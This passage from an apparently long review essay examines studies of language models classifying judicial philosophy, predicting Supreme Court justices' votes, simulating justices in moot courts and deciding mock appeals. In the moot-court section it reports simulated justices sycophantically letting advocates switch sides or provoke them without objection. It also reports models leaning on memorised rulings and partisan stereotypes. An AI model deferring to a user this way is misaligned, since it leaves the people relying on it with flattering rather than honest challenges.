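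One reason is that the same words can serve as different kinds of argument depending on context. Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, gives an example from the German Federal Constitutional Court. A sentence quoting the word "redetermination" from section 46 of an electoral law looks, on its own, like an argument about wording. But the sentence before it shows that the court was interpreting section 37, so the quotation is an argument from how the law's provisions fit together. Ringe adds that scholars have long acknowledged that they disagree on the exact definitions of these kinds of argument.

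### How models label an opinion

The models received the facts of a case, the key question and both opinions, and answered the same fourteen questions. They were instructed to judge only the reasoning in the opinion, to ignore the justice's reputation and party, and not to base any answer solely on whether the result was liberal or conservative.

The researchers report that the leading models agreed with the annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another. On the five questions where the annotators agreed most, the models matched an individual annotator between 75.3 and 78.9 percent of the time on average. Agreement was lower for both models and annotators on equality and politics, where the models' rates were 48.2 and 53.7 percent, each within three points of the human figure.

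Every model agreed with the annotators more when it read the two opinions together than when it read each one alone. The researchers think this is because the annotators also read them together. But reading opinions in pairs may also make their differences seem larger. A mildly purposive opinion could be labeled "purposivism" because the opinion beside it is strongly textualist, even though its author would not accept that label. A profile built from such labels would caricature the justices by exaggerating their differences.

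Seven of the ten models most often disagreed with an annotator by answering "hard to say" when the annotator had chosen A or B. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 most often disagreed by choosing the opposite view. All ten models answered "hard to say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three had chosen differently. This is encouraging, because a model that is unsure where experts disagree is more useful than one that is always confident. It is also a little surprising, because the instructions warned against choosing "hard to say" merely because the evidence was brief or implicit.

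GPT-4 did much worse on a similar task in 2023. Thalken and colleagues gave it the same definitions they had given their law students. It found 81 percent of the paragraphs the students had labeled formal, but the students agreed with only 23 percent of its "formal" labels, because it called a great deal of ordinary legal writing formalist. Its best F1 score, averaged over the three labels, was 0.45. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most instances of a label and rarely applies the label wrongly.) LEGAL-BERT, a much smaller model trained on the students' labels, scored 0.70.

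Prompting alone now seems to work better. Ringe gave four models written definitions of four kinds of argument (from wording, context within the law, legislative history and purpose) and had them classify individual sentences. Their average F1 scores ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100. Arguments from wording were usually the easiest to identify and arguments from context the hardest. The scores don't measure progress exactly, because the German sentences, the American paragraphs and LePhilBench's whole opinions are such different material, but newer models clearly need less special training to do this work tolerably well.

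High agreement with annotators cannot reveal a mistake that models and annotators share. If both apply the same stereotype of originalism, the model will score well. As a partial check, Thalken and colleagues compared LEGAL-BERT's labels with the conclusions legal historians had drawn from reading the opinions, and the two broadly matched. Formal reasoning was common between the Civil War and the First World War, grand reasoning rose sharply in 1937, and formal reasoning returned in the 1980s. Thalken and Stiglitz later extended the measurements to cover 1870 to 2024. LePhilBench has no comparable outside check, and none of its annotators was there to represent originalists or living constitutionalists.

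### Predicting an unnamed justice

For the prediction task, the researchers turned each justice's earlier opinions into fourteen numbers, one per question. A model labeled the opinions, and the researchers scored each label as −1 for option A, +1 for option B or 0 for "hard to say". They then averaged the nonzero scores for each question. For example, a justice with eight originalist opinions, two living-constitutionalist opinions and twenty labeled "hard to say" would score (−8 + 2) ÷ 10, or −0.6, on question 10.

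This method discards some useful information. A justice with one originalist opinion and nothing else on the subject would score −1, and so look more committed than the justice with eight. A score of 0 can mean that the justice is evenly divided or that there is no evidence either way.

The model then received the facts of a new case, the key question, the fourteen numbers, and definitions of the options. It was not told the justice's name or whether the justice was on the winning side. It had to answer yes or no as the justice would.

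To see how much the profile helped, the researchers also ran the task without one. The model then always scores exactly 50 percent. Each case has two justices to predict, one who wrote the Court's opinion and one who wrote the dissent, and they gave opposite answers. Without a profile, the model has the same information about both justices and gives the same answer for both, so it is right about one and wrong about the other.

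GPT-5.6-Sol's results were close to the average. The researchers ran each model three times, which makes 330 predictions for justices who wrote for the Court and 330 for dissenters. Without a profile, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the Court's answer 314 times and the dissent's answer 16 times, so it was right about 314 justices who wrote for the Court and 16 dissenters, or 330 out of 660. With profiles, it was right about 291 justices who wrote for the Court (23 fewer) and 118 dissenters (102 more), or 409 out of 660 (61.97 percent).

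| Model | Gave the Court's answer without a profile | Right about Court authors, with profile | Right about dissenters, with profile | Right overall, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.85% | 89.09% | 53.33% | 71.21% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 92.73% | 80.00% | 56.97% | 68.48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.67% | 81.52% | 48.79% | 65.15% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.15% | 88.18% | 35.76% | 61.97% |
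| GPT-5.6-Luna | 91.52% | 82.73% | 20.30% | 51.52% |
| Average of all ten | 90.88% | 82.94% | 40.55% | 61.74% |

All ten models improved with the profiles, by 11.74 points on average, which shows that the profiles carried information. If the profiles had only made the models change answers at random, the models would have lost as many correct answers on Court authors as they gained on dissenters, and overall accuracy would have stayed at 50 percent.

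But the models still gave the Court's answer for about 59 percent of the dissenters. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 were right about more than half of them. A school of thought's distinctive views are easiest to see where it disagrees with the prevailing answer, so a model that tends to give the official ruling when asked to speak for a justice who rejected it would leave those views out.

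The researchers also tried other ways of building the profile. Using only the latest relevant opinion reduced the average gain to 8.8 points. Giving more weight to recent opinions and including opinions the justice joined but did not write raised it to 12.7. A longer record seems to work better than the most recent opinion alone.

### Philosophy, memory or politics

The models may have improved for reasons that have little to do with philosophy, such as remembering the rulings. Without any profile, they gave the Court's answer in 90.88 percent of cases, whereas always choosing the more common answer, yes or no, would have matched the Court in only 57.27 percent. Even good forecasters are less accurate before a ruling. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on fifteen years of Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments. It correctly predicted 82 percent of case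 outcomes in the term that began in October 2024, compared with 76 percent for a crowd of human forecasters. The LePhilBench models had much less information, and all their cases had divided the Court. They most likely knew the rulings from their training data, as the researchers also conclude.

Memory could also account for part of the improvement with profiles. Fourteen numbers may be enough to suggest a particular justice, and a model that guesses the profile is Clarence Thomas's may remember how he voted, even if his name is withheld. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest testing models on unfamiliar cases and with invented profiles. For example, one could reverse only a justice's textualism score, so that remembered votes would not help, and see whether the prediction changes in cases about the wording of a statute but not in others.

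The other possible explanation is politics. Question 2 is openly political, and the researchers say that legal philosophy and political ideology are hard to separate, so they removed that question and ran the prediction task with the other thirteen. With this shorter profile, the models still scored 10.14 points higher than with no profile, compared with about 11.9 points higher for the full profile built in the same way.

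So the explicit political score accounts for little of the gain, but politics may still account for more of it. Several of the remaining questions also separate liberal justices from conservative ones, including those on equality, minority rights and living constitutionalism, and a model could infer a justice's politics from them. The researchers also gave the models one question's score at a time, and thirteen of the fourteen scores, all except precedent, improved accuracy by themselves. This could be because the scores partly measure the same left–right division, or because each captures something useful of its own. A better test would compare the thirteen scores with the party of the president who appointed the justice, because the philosophy would be adding nothing if party alone did as well.

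Research on new cases gives some reason to suspect that models rely on politics to predict justices' votes. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term opened, so the rulings could not have been in their original training data. Much of the models' accuracy about individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than legal analysis. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. Here again, the models seem to have caricatured the justices, this time by overestimating how partisan they were.

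### Recognizing a philosophy and reasoning from it

Even a model that did none of this and used the profiles as the researchers intended would have shown only that it can recognize a philosophy in a text and guess which result the philosophy favors. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* describes the prediction results as evidence of a strong potential to apply legal philosophy as legal professionals do, but lawyers must also argue for their conclusions, and neither task requires a model to write an argument.

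A model can recognize a judicial philosophy and still fail to reason from it. In *Judge AI*, GPT-4o predicted that fictional judges with different philosophies would rule differently on a war crimes appeal, but when told to adopt each philosophy itself, it affirmed the conviction every time. GPT-4o is an old model now, and newer ones may do better, but the result shows why a good recognition score should not be treated as a measure of reasoning.

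The labels also don't record how well an opinion is argued, and Ringe left this out deliberately. The German scholar whose definitions he used held that a single official's opinion does not establish what the legislature intended. Ringe dropped that condition, partly because applying it would have meant judging whether the court's argument was sound, and he only wanted to record what kind of argument it was. LePhilBench's annotators likewise recorded which way an opinion leaned. An opinion that cites founding-era sources carelessly should still be labeled originalist, though other originalists may think it is bad originalism. A model can learn to spot such citations without learning to recognize what is wrong with them.

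### Whether adherents would accept the options

LePhilBench's labels depend on the wording of its options, and members of the schools would probably object to some of them.

Option A of question 1 defines natural law as the view that "law is valid only if it reflects moral principles or fundamental human justice." Some natural lawyers have written as if they believed this, but John Finnis, perhaps the best-known modern defender of natural law, accepts that an unjust law can be legally valid. He argues that it is defective as law because it lacks the moral authority that law ought to have. An annotator might also choose natural law because a justice uses moral reasoning, such as asking whether a punishment is really cruel. But a positivist can say that the Eighth Amendment is valid because the states ratified it, and that it happens to require judges to consider cruelty.

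Question 5 uses the term "judicial activism", which is usually an accusation, but defines it favorably as intervening assertively to protect rights or promote justice. Even so, Brennan, who disclaimed ruling by personal preference, would hardly have called himself an activist. The restraint option, which describes a judge who avoids overturning laws unless they are clearly unconstitutional, is difficult to apply to Scalia. He would have said that he left abortion to the legislatures because the Constitution does not address it, and that judges must enforce the text on the issues it does address. He might look restrained in one case and activist in the next while following the same method in both.

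The wording of question 10 is closer to what originalists say, except for the reference to "original understanding". The definition of living constitutionalism is that constitutional meaning "evolves with societal changes", which leaves out the pluralism that Griffin stresses.

It is hard to tell how much the wording affected the results. Annotators and models used the same definitions, so a poor definition need not lower their agreement, and a crude one might raise it by making the choice easier. Researchers could test this by asking committed members of each school to rewrite the options and label a sample of opinions again. Large changes in the labels would show where the benchmark had measured the outsiders' version of a school.

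### No test of Dworkin's interpretivism

None of the fourteen questions offers Dworkin's interpretivism as an answer, and his views do not fit easily into the options that are there:

- On law and morality, Dworkin denied that the two are separate, but he did not think that a rule has to be just in order to be law. A judge may find that the past decisions leave no room for the just answer.
- On rules and consequences, he rejected mechanical rule-following, and he also argued at length against pragmatism, because it lets judges disregard past decisions whenever doing so would make the future better.
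- On constitutional meaning, his abstract principle against cruelty does not evolve. When judges come to see that a punishment is cruel, they have understood the principle better.
- On the strength of rights, "trumps" is Dworkin's own word. The benchmark's definition says that rights should override public interests and rarely be limited. Dworkin did give rights priority over ordinary collective goals, but he allowed limits to protect other people's rights or prevent a catastrophe.

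An annotator reading a faithful Dworkinian opinion would have to answer "hard to say" to some of these questions or choose the nearest option. The profile would omit the "hard to say" answers, and the nearest options would often also describe a liberal living constitutionalist. Either way, readers could not tell from the fourteen numbers whether a model can distinguish a Dworkinian from a liberal living constitutionalist.

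A SCOTUSblog analysis comes a little closer. It scored the Court's majority opinions from the 2024–25 term from 0 to 20 on each of several kinds of reasoning, including moral reasoning. Because each kind was scored separately, an opinion could score high on both precedent and moral reasoning, and Dworkin thought a good opinion should rely on both. But high scores on both would not make an opinion Dworkinian, because the moral principle has to explain the precedents, and an opinion can discuss the two without connecting them.

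As of December 2026, no published study appears to test whether language models can recognize Dworkinian interpretivism or reason from it. The existing work is theoretical, such as Caputo's argument about what AI alignment can learn from jurisprudence, which draws on Dworkin's claim that people need values to make sense of language. Empirical studies may be lacking partly because material is scarce. Researchers can collect opinions by justices who call themselves originalists, but judges seldom describe their own work in Dworkin's terms.

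A test could be done without such opinions. One of Dworkin's favorite examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who poisoned his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The will was valid, and the statute on wills had no provision about murderers. The court refused him the inheritance on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought this principle was part of the law because it helped explain and justify many earlier decisions.

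Researchers could give a model the same case with two different sets of invented precedents, one in which courts regularly stop wrongdoers from keeping what they gain and one in which courts regularly let them keep it. A Dworkinian would find the argument against the murderer much harder to make with the second set, because the principle that wrongdoers should not profit would no longer fit the record, and might have to look for a different principle. If a model's opinions were based only on which result is fair, they would be nearly the same both times. The researchers could then hold the precedents constant and offer two principles that fit them equally well, to test whether the model selects the morally better one and justifies the choice. Philosophers and lawyers who hold Dworkin's view would need to grade the opinions, since much of the skill is in the reasoning.

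## Simulating individual justices

LePhilBench withheld the justices' names, but a lawyer preparing for a Supreme Court argument will face nine particular justices. The lawyer may want to know what Justice Amy Coney Barrett is likely to ask, how she will react to a weak answer and how she will vote. A model that predicts one of these well may predict the others poorly, and researchers have mostly tested the three separately.

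### A moot court with simulated justices

During Supreme Court arguments, the justices interrupt each side's advocate with questions. Advocates rehearse in moot courts, where other people play the judges, and well-funded clients can hire former judges for this. When Dale Ho was a civil rights lawyer, he used to practice in front of a mirror, drawing questions at random from index cards. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem et al., 2026) tests whether language models can play the justices in these rehearsals.

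They took the transcripts of 62 cases from the Court's 2024–25 term and divided them into 168 sections, each beginning with one advocate's opening statement. The model received the facts of the case, the legal question, the transcript up to some point and the name of the justice who spoke next. It then had to write that justice's remark. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, all of them now well behind the leading models, with three prompts:

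- The default prompt named the justice and asked for a remark consistent with that justice's style of statutory interpretation and "known politics".
- The profile prompt added a short written account of the justice's judicial philosophy.
- The moot court prompt kept the profile but had the justice judge a student competition and call out even the smallest logical errors.

They also built agents from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. Before answering, an agent could take up to ten steps to reason, search the briefs and background material, or look up the justice's voting record. Some of the background material came from Google results. The researchers do not describe excluding pages published after the argument, so an agent might have found a report of what the justices asked.

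Zhang and colleagues wrote the profiles by condensing what scholars and other commentators had published about each justice, which they acknowledge required considerable subjective judgment. Barrett would probably accept her profile, which states something close to Solum's Fixation Thesis. Justice Elena Kagan might object to her profile's label of "pragmatist and living constitutionalist", since she told the Senate in 2010 that "we are all originalists" and later said much the same about textualism. The source for Justice Clarence Thomas's profile is a 2008 book note in the Harvard Law Review titled *Justice Thomas's Inconsistent Originalism*. Seven of the nine profiles also place the justice in the Court's liberal or conservative bloc, so a model could rely on that label and ignore the rest of the profile.

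### What the raters preferred

The researchers divided their 20 measures into two layers, realism and usefulness for training. The realism measures assess whether a remark would be plausible in the courtroom. The researchers considered realism necessary for training but not sufficient, because a believable question can still be an easy one. The usefulness measures assess whether the questions raise the right legal issues, vary in type, catch bad logic and put enough pressure on the advocate.

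One test of realism used human raters, who were law students and graduate students working on AI and law. None had argued before an appellate court. At each chosen point in an argument, they compared two possible remarks by the same justice and picked the more realistic one, declared a tie or marked both as bad. The possible remarks were the real one, one from each model using the default prompt and one from each agent. The weighted win rate is the number of wins plus half the number of ties, divided by the total number of comparisons.

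| Source of the remark | Preferred | Other remark preferred | Tie or raters split | Both bad | Weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agent | 72 | 31 | 25 | 24 | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66 | 37 | 34 | 15 | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 46 | 31 | 13 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 41 | 26 | 23 | 49.3% |
| Real justices | 46 | 55 | 33 | 18 | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o, agent | 45 | 52 | 32 | 23 | 40.1% |
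| Qwen3-32B | 42 | 58 | 24 | 28 | 35.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 60 | 28 | 28 | 32.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, agent | 24 | 75 | 17 | 36 | 21.4% |

Four of the eight simulators had higher win rates than the real justices. But each rate combines comparisons with all the other candidates, so 55.6 and 41.1 percent don't come from a head-to-head comparison. The real justices' results are easier to interpret because their remarks were compared only with simulated ones. Raters preferred the simulated remark 55 times and the real one 46 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample was also small. Each candidate was compared with eight others, so its 152 comparisons cover only 19 points in the arguments.

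The raters did not reliably rate the justices' real remarks as more realistic than the simulated ones, which is an impressive result for the models. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperformed the justices. The prompts told the models to probe the advocate's argument, whereas a real justice sometimes makes a neutral comment about procedure. A rater may find the probing question more convincing.

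The raters also could judge the remarks only against their own idea of how a justice talks. A simulated remark that fits that idea closely can seem more realistic than the real one, so a caricature could score well on this kind of test. The raters disagreed more often about the real remarks than about any simulator's, which suggests that real justices are less typical than people expect.

### Rude, provocative and turncoat advocates

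The other test of realism replaced the advocate's last answer with an outrageous remark. GPT-4o wrote 50 remarks that broke courtroom decorum, 50 that provoked the justice politically and 50 in which advocates argued against their own side. One advocate responded to a question about a 1946 rule by suggesting that everyone wear fedoras and smoke cigars in court. Another told Barrett, in a case about parents' religious objections to schoolbooks, that shielding children from the idea that gender is a spectrum does them a disservice.

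Even the best simulators, Llama and the Gemini versions, challenged breaches of decorum less than 40 percent of the time. For political provocation and changes of side, the rate was below 10 percent, and only the Gemini versions objected at a meaningful rate. GPT-4o ignored the fedora remark and asked about the text of the rule.

These numbers are probably less precise than they look. Qwen3-32B did the scoring, and its instructions for political provocation were to check whether the justice had called out *inconsistent argument*. A simulated Barrett who rejected the advocate's politics but didn't mention consistency should not have counted. According to a footnote, Qwen also scored each kind of objection across the complete set of remarks. If the percentages are shares of that set, even a perfect justice would get a low score on each, though the results caption indicates that the researchers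 calculated them separately.

Some of the published examples are also debatable. In one, an advocate for the government has just abandoned the government's position. Gemini's reply restates the position from "your argument until a moment ago" and asks, "Is that still your position?" The researchers present this as sycophantic, but a real justice might ask the same question. The reply they present as a successful objection to the same remark disputes the advocate's view of the Court's role but does not mention the change of sides.

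There is also no figure for real justices, because real advocates seldom behave this way. One could reasonably expect a justice to object, but some would let a rude remark pass, and a justice who liked a concession might accept it. The default prompt also said that what mattered most was to "fully flesh out an advocate's argument", which could lead a model to ignore rudeness.

I doubt these problems explain the whole result, though. It is extraordinary for an advocate to switch sides in the middle of an argument, yet most of the simulated justices almost never remarked on it.

 

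Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy. Training on human preferences tends to discourage models from disagreeing with the user, and here the advocate takes the user's place. Another possible explanation is that advocates in real transcripts almost never behave this way, so the training text may make an ordinary legal question the most likely next remark. Asking the same models, outside the role, whether the advocate had just changed sides would help distinguish these explanations. If a model answered correctly but still did not mention the change when playing Kavanaugh, the problem would be its portrayal of the justice rather than its understanding of the exchange.

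On a separate set of 176 exchanges with planted errors, the best simulators caught more than 80 percent of cases for seven of the ten kinds of error, including false dichotomies. They did poorly on unrepresentative samples and on confusions between percentages and absolute numbers. The moot court prompt, which included an instruction to look for errors, worked better than the other prompts.

### Sounding right and behaving right

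Raters in this study judged one remark at a time, mostly in ordinary exchanges. Nearly any justice could plausibly ask a pointed question about the wording of a statute at nearly any moment, so a model can do well without knowing much about the justice or even following the argument closely. To behave as the justice would, a model must also respond to what the advocate has just said, even when it is strange, and choose among the many things a justice could do next.

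The simulated questions were more combative overall than the real ones, partly because real arguments often begin with neutral questions about the facts. Yet the same simulators let advocates abandon their cases, so a hostile tone does not necessarily mean that a question is based on the advocate's previous answer.

The simulators also asked a narrower range of questions. The researchers classified remarks in three ways, and in each the simulators concentrated on one or two types, such as criticism of the advocate's position or questions about how far a legal rule reaches. They rarely made jokes or remarks intended for another justice. Zhang and colleagues reasonably consider these less important for training, but a portrayal of a justice who often makes either would be incomplete without them.

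Hypothetical questions matter for both purposes. Justices invent facts to find out where an advocate's proposed rule stops, and Stephen Breyer was famous for doing so. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) write in *Facts & Fictions*, a later blog post about the study, that the simulators almost never asked hypotheticals, though the original article reports some under one classification.

A simulator can ask a realistic mix of question types and still be unconvincing. Under one way of classifying questions, the gpt-oss-120b agent came closest to the real distribution, but raters liked its remarks least. They commented that it often confused which side the advocate represented.

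To measure how well the simulators covered legal issues, the researchers used a model to list the issues in 30 transcript sections. Each simulator then wrote three questions for each of the nine justices in response to the opening statement. Five of the eight simulators addressed at least part of more than 60 percent of the issues. When a question had to address every part of an issue to count, the best simulator covered 41 percent.

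The stricter standard is very hard to meet. In a tax case, one issue was whether decisions by the tax agency's appeals office were formal and binding or informal and without future effect. One simulated question was why such a decision could not be appealed. It met the looser standard but not the stricter one, though advocates preparing for the argument would probably have found the question useful.

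### Which justice is speaking?

These results don't show that the simulated Barrett was closer to the real Barrett than to the real Kagan. The coverage measure pools the questions of all nine simulated justices, so an issue that Barrett raised in court counts as covered if the simulated Sonia Sotomayor asked about it. The comparison of question types also pools the justices.

GPT-4o's questions were more neutral in tone when it simulated Chief Justice John Roberts than when it simulated Justice Samuel Alito, which matches earlier research on how the two men question advocates. But adding the written profile made no noticeable difference to tone.

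The profile may have been redundant, because the default prompt already gave the justice's name and mentioned known politics, and the models had presumably read a great deal about all nine justices in training. Tone also reveals little about judicial philosophy, since an originalist and a pragmatist can be equally harsh. A profile should change the content of the questions. Justice Neil Gorsuch would more often ask what a phrase meant when Congress enacted it, and Kagan, if her profile is right, would more often ask what would happen in practice under each reading. The raters could not settle whether the profiles helped with this, because they never saw remarks written from the profile prompt.

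One could test whether simulated questions resemble a particular justice's by removing the names and asking experienced Supreme Court lawyers which justice was supposed to be speaking. The lawyers' accuracy on real questions would provide a baseline, since even those may be hard to attribute. One could also swap the profiles. If a model given Gorsuch's name and Sotomayor's profile still produced questions typical of Gorsuch, it would be relying on the name rather than the profile.

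Commercial claims should also be judged by whether a system suggests a useful question or predicts what a particular justice will do. Neal Katyal, who argued against President Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, said in a TED talk that he had prepared with Harvey, an AI platform for lawyers, trained on 25 years of justices' questions. According to LexBlog, Katyal said that Harvey had predicted a month ahead that Barrett would ask about license fees, and had identified a way for Roberts to vote for his side while protecting the Court as an institution. LexBlog objects that the talk does not explain how Harvey derived these insights from the data.

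A correct prediction is hard to assess without knowing how many predictions the tool made. In any important case, a list of a hundred likely questions would include some that the justices asked. The law professor Josh Blackman found that many of Harvey's outputs were only topically related to the justices' actual questions. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with the gap they found between loose and strict coverage.

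### Nine small models and their votes

A predicted vote is easier to check than a simulated question, because the Court eventually publishes how each justice voted. People were predicting votes long before language models could. Blackman recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy that he started FantasySCOTUS, a prediction league, in 2009. Its best players predicted up to 85 percent of cases correctly, and a machine learning algorithm he later built with colleagues reached about 70 percent.

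*Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023) was an early attempt to use a language model, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to simulate the nine justices who sat together from 2010 to 2016. Hamilton first trained one model on the Court's unanimous cases, then made nine copies and trained each on the opinions of a single justice. Each copy received a short description of a case, wrote an opinion and voted, and the majority of the nine votes decided the outcome.

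On 96 cases held back from training, the simulated Court was right 60 percent of the time. A single model trained on majority opinions was right 54 percent of the time, so modeling the justices separately seems to have helped. Individual accuracy was highest for Alito (65 percent) and Ruth Bader Ginsburg (62 percent) and lowest for Sotomayor (51 percent) and Antonin Scalia (50 percent). The model trained on Scalia's opinions predicted his votes no better than chance, even though he explained his method in public more fully than almost any other justice.

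Even 60 percent may not be impressive. Legalytics, a newsletter on Supreme Court statistics, notes that the Court has historically ruled for the petitioner, the side asking it to overturn a lower court's decision, at least 66 percent of the time. Always guessing the petitioner might therefore have matched or beaten the simulation. The case descriptions also came from summaries the Court issues with its rulings, so their wording could have hinted at the result.

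The simulated opinions cited precedents that did not exist, yet the models still predicted the justices' votes better than chance. Hamilton infers that real decisions may not always rest on legally coherent reasons. But the models could have learned how certain kinds of cases tend to be decided, which would help them predict votes whatever the justices' reasons were.

Hamilton also found that the models tended to be more accurate for justices who less often supported overturning or reinterpreting precedent, with a correlation of 0.56. Hamilton took this as a sign that conservative justices follow ideology more than legal reasoning. But with only nine justices, a correlation of that size could plausibly be chance, and the least predictable justice was Scalia, a conservative.

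### Why accuracy flatters the newer models

Stillwell and Harrington tested far more capable models on the term that began in October 2025 and found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well. They nevertheless conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of the models' accuracy about individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment.

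Two 6–3 rulings show how this can happen. In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Court stopped the president from taking control of the National Guard in Illinois, and in *Learning Resources* it struck down his tariffs. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted against the president in the first case and for him in the second. Gorsuch did the reverse, and every other justice voted the same way both times.

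If a model had predicted that all six Republican appointees would side with Trump and all three Democratic appointees against him, it would have been right about six of the nine justices (67 percent) in each case but wrong about the winner both times. It would also have missed the difference between Kavanaugh and Gorsuch, which is what a simulation of individual justices is meant to capture.

Unanimous cases can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If a model predicts a 6–3 ideological split and all nine justices vote with the predicted majority, it gets the winner and two-thirds of the votes right, even though it wrongly expected the justices to divide along ideological lines. Stillwell and Harrington found that the models were prone to this kind of error.

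Counting individual votes also overstates the amount of evidence. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* lists 57 argued cases decided by written opinion, which would make 513 votes if all nine justices took part in each, but justices who usually vote together do not provide independent tests. If only case outcomes are counted, a model that was right in three-quarters of the 57 cases would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank models of similar ability.

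A fairer score would count only how much the model improves on a simple rule, such as predicting that each justice votes the way their bloc usually does. The most informative votes are those where the rule fails. A similar difficulty arose with LePhilBench's anonymous profiles, where the models did worst on the justices who departed from the Court's answer.

### Training a model on one judge's writing

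*JudgeMeNot* (Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg, 2026) returns to Hamilton's idea of giving each judge a separate model. It trains models to imitate individual judges who write in Hebrew, which has much less available text than English.

A judge's rulings are hard to train a model on because they mix reasoning with procedure and facts, and because they aren't written as answers to questions. The researchers built an automated process that turns raw rulings into questions paired with the judge's reasoning. Of the methods they tried, training a model first to continue the judge's raw text and then on these pairs scored highest on similarity of vocabulary, style and meaning.

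Razumenko and colleagues call the output "indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges". According to *JudgeMeNot*, Papernotes' summary of the research, the evidence for this was that an automatic classifier told real text from generated text with 49.8 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing. The classifier told two human judges apart with 84.3 percent accuracy, so the judges did have recognizable styles.

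However, the same classifier identified text from the untrained model only 70.3 percent of the time, which suggests that it was not especially good at detecting machine writing. It also did no better than chance on models trained only on the questions and answers, even though the two-stage method produced text measurably closer to the judges' own. A model can therefore pass this test without capturing everything the other measures can detect.

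"Indistinguishable" here describes short pieces of reasoning. According to Papernotes, the method does not model how a judge reasons through a whole case. A model could, for example, reproduce a judge's typical sentences about the credibility of witnesses but accept testimony that the judge would reject. Testing for this would require cases that the judge decided after the training data ended, and readers who know the judge's work well enough to notice a step in the argument that the judge would not take. An ideological Turing test relies on readers with such knowledge, which an authorship classifier lacks.

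## Asking a model to decide as human judges do

Legal realists have long argued that a judge's ruling may be influenced by more than the legal reasons given in the opinion. Experimenters can look for those influences by giving different judges the same case with one detail changed. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used language models to repeat two such experiments that other researchers had run on human judges. This let them compare the models with how judges actually decided cases, rather than only with their written opinions.

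### One appeal in four versions

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior military officer of aiding and abetting crimes against civilians by supporting the army that committed them. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that the officer specifically directed this support toward the crimes.

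The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling by the tribunal that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported affirming the conviction. The others received a ruling that required it, which supported reversal. Neither ruling was binding, though judges usually give such precedents weight. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A formalist would follow the precedent and treat the two men alike. If the realists are right about judges, Horvat should win more often than Vuković.

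Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, repeated the experiment with 91 elite US law students. For *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that it was an appeals judge at the tribunal and had it decide each version 25 times. The differences they report between the groups imply these rates of affirming the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
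|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The students and GPT-4o affirmed the conviction more often when precedent supported doing so, and the defendant's character made little difference to them. The judges upheld Vuković's conviction much more often than Horvat's, and precedent had no detectable effect on them. Law professors had wrongly predicted in a survey that precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant's character would.

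Most of the gap between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the first row; in the other three, they were within 16 percentage points of each other. The published figures imply that only about ten judges decided the version in the first row, and that four of them affirmed. The judges' pattern is also odd, because if sympathy influenced them, they should have been most willing to free Horvat when precedent favored him too. Yet about five out of six upheld his conviction in that version. Posner and Saran suspect that the small sample is the reason.

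A larger study gives some support to the finding about precedent. In *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021), 299 judges from seven countries decided an international criminal appeal. Precedent had a barely detectable effect on their decisions, and its estimated effect was smaller than that of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

GPT-4o did not always decide as a formalist would. When precedent supported reversal, it still affirmed about three-quarters of the time, more often than the students did. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may lean toward affirming because appeals courts usually affirm.

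None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and neither did the students or GPT-4o. The judges wrote about precedent, the statute and occasionally policy. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model trained on judicial opinions to decide as judges do. The model would learn to write as though sympathy played no part, and might well decide that way too.

### Prompting GPT-4o to decide like the judges

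Posner and Saran then tried several prompts intended to bring GPT-4o closer to the judges. In one, they asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would affirm. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. Those answers are close to the real judges' overall rate of about 74 percent, but the judges' rate ranged from 40 to 100 percent across the versions. GPT-4o's predictions entirely missed the effect of the defendant's character.

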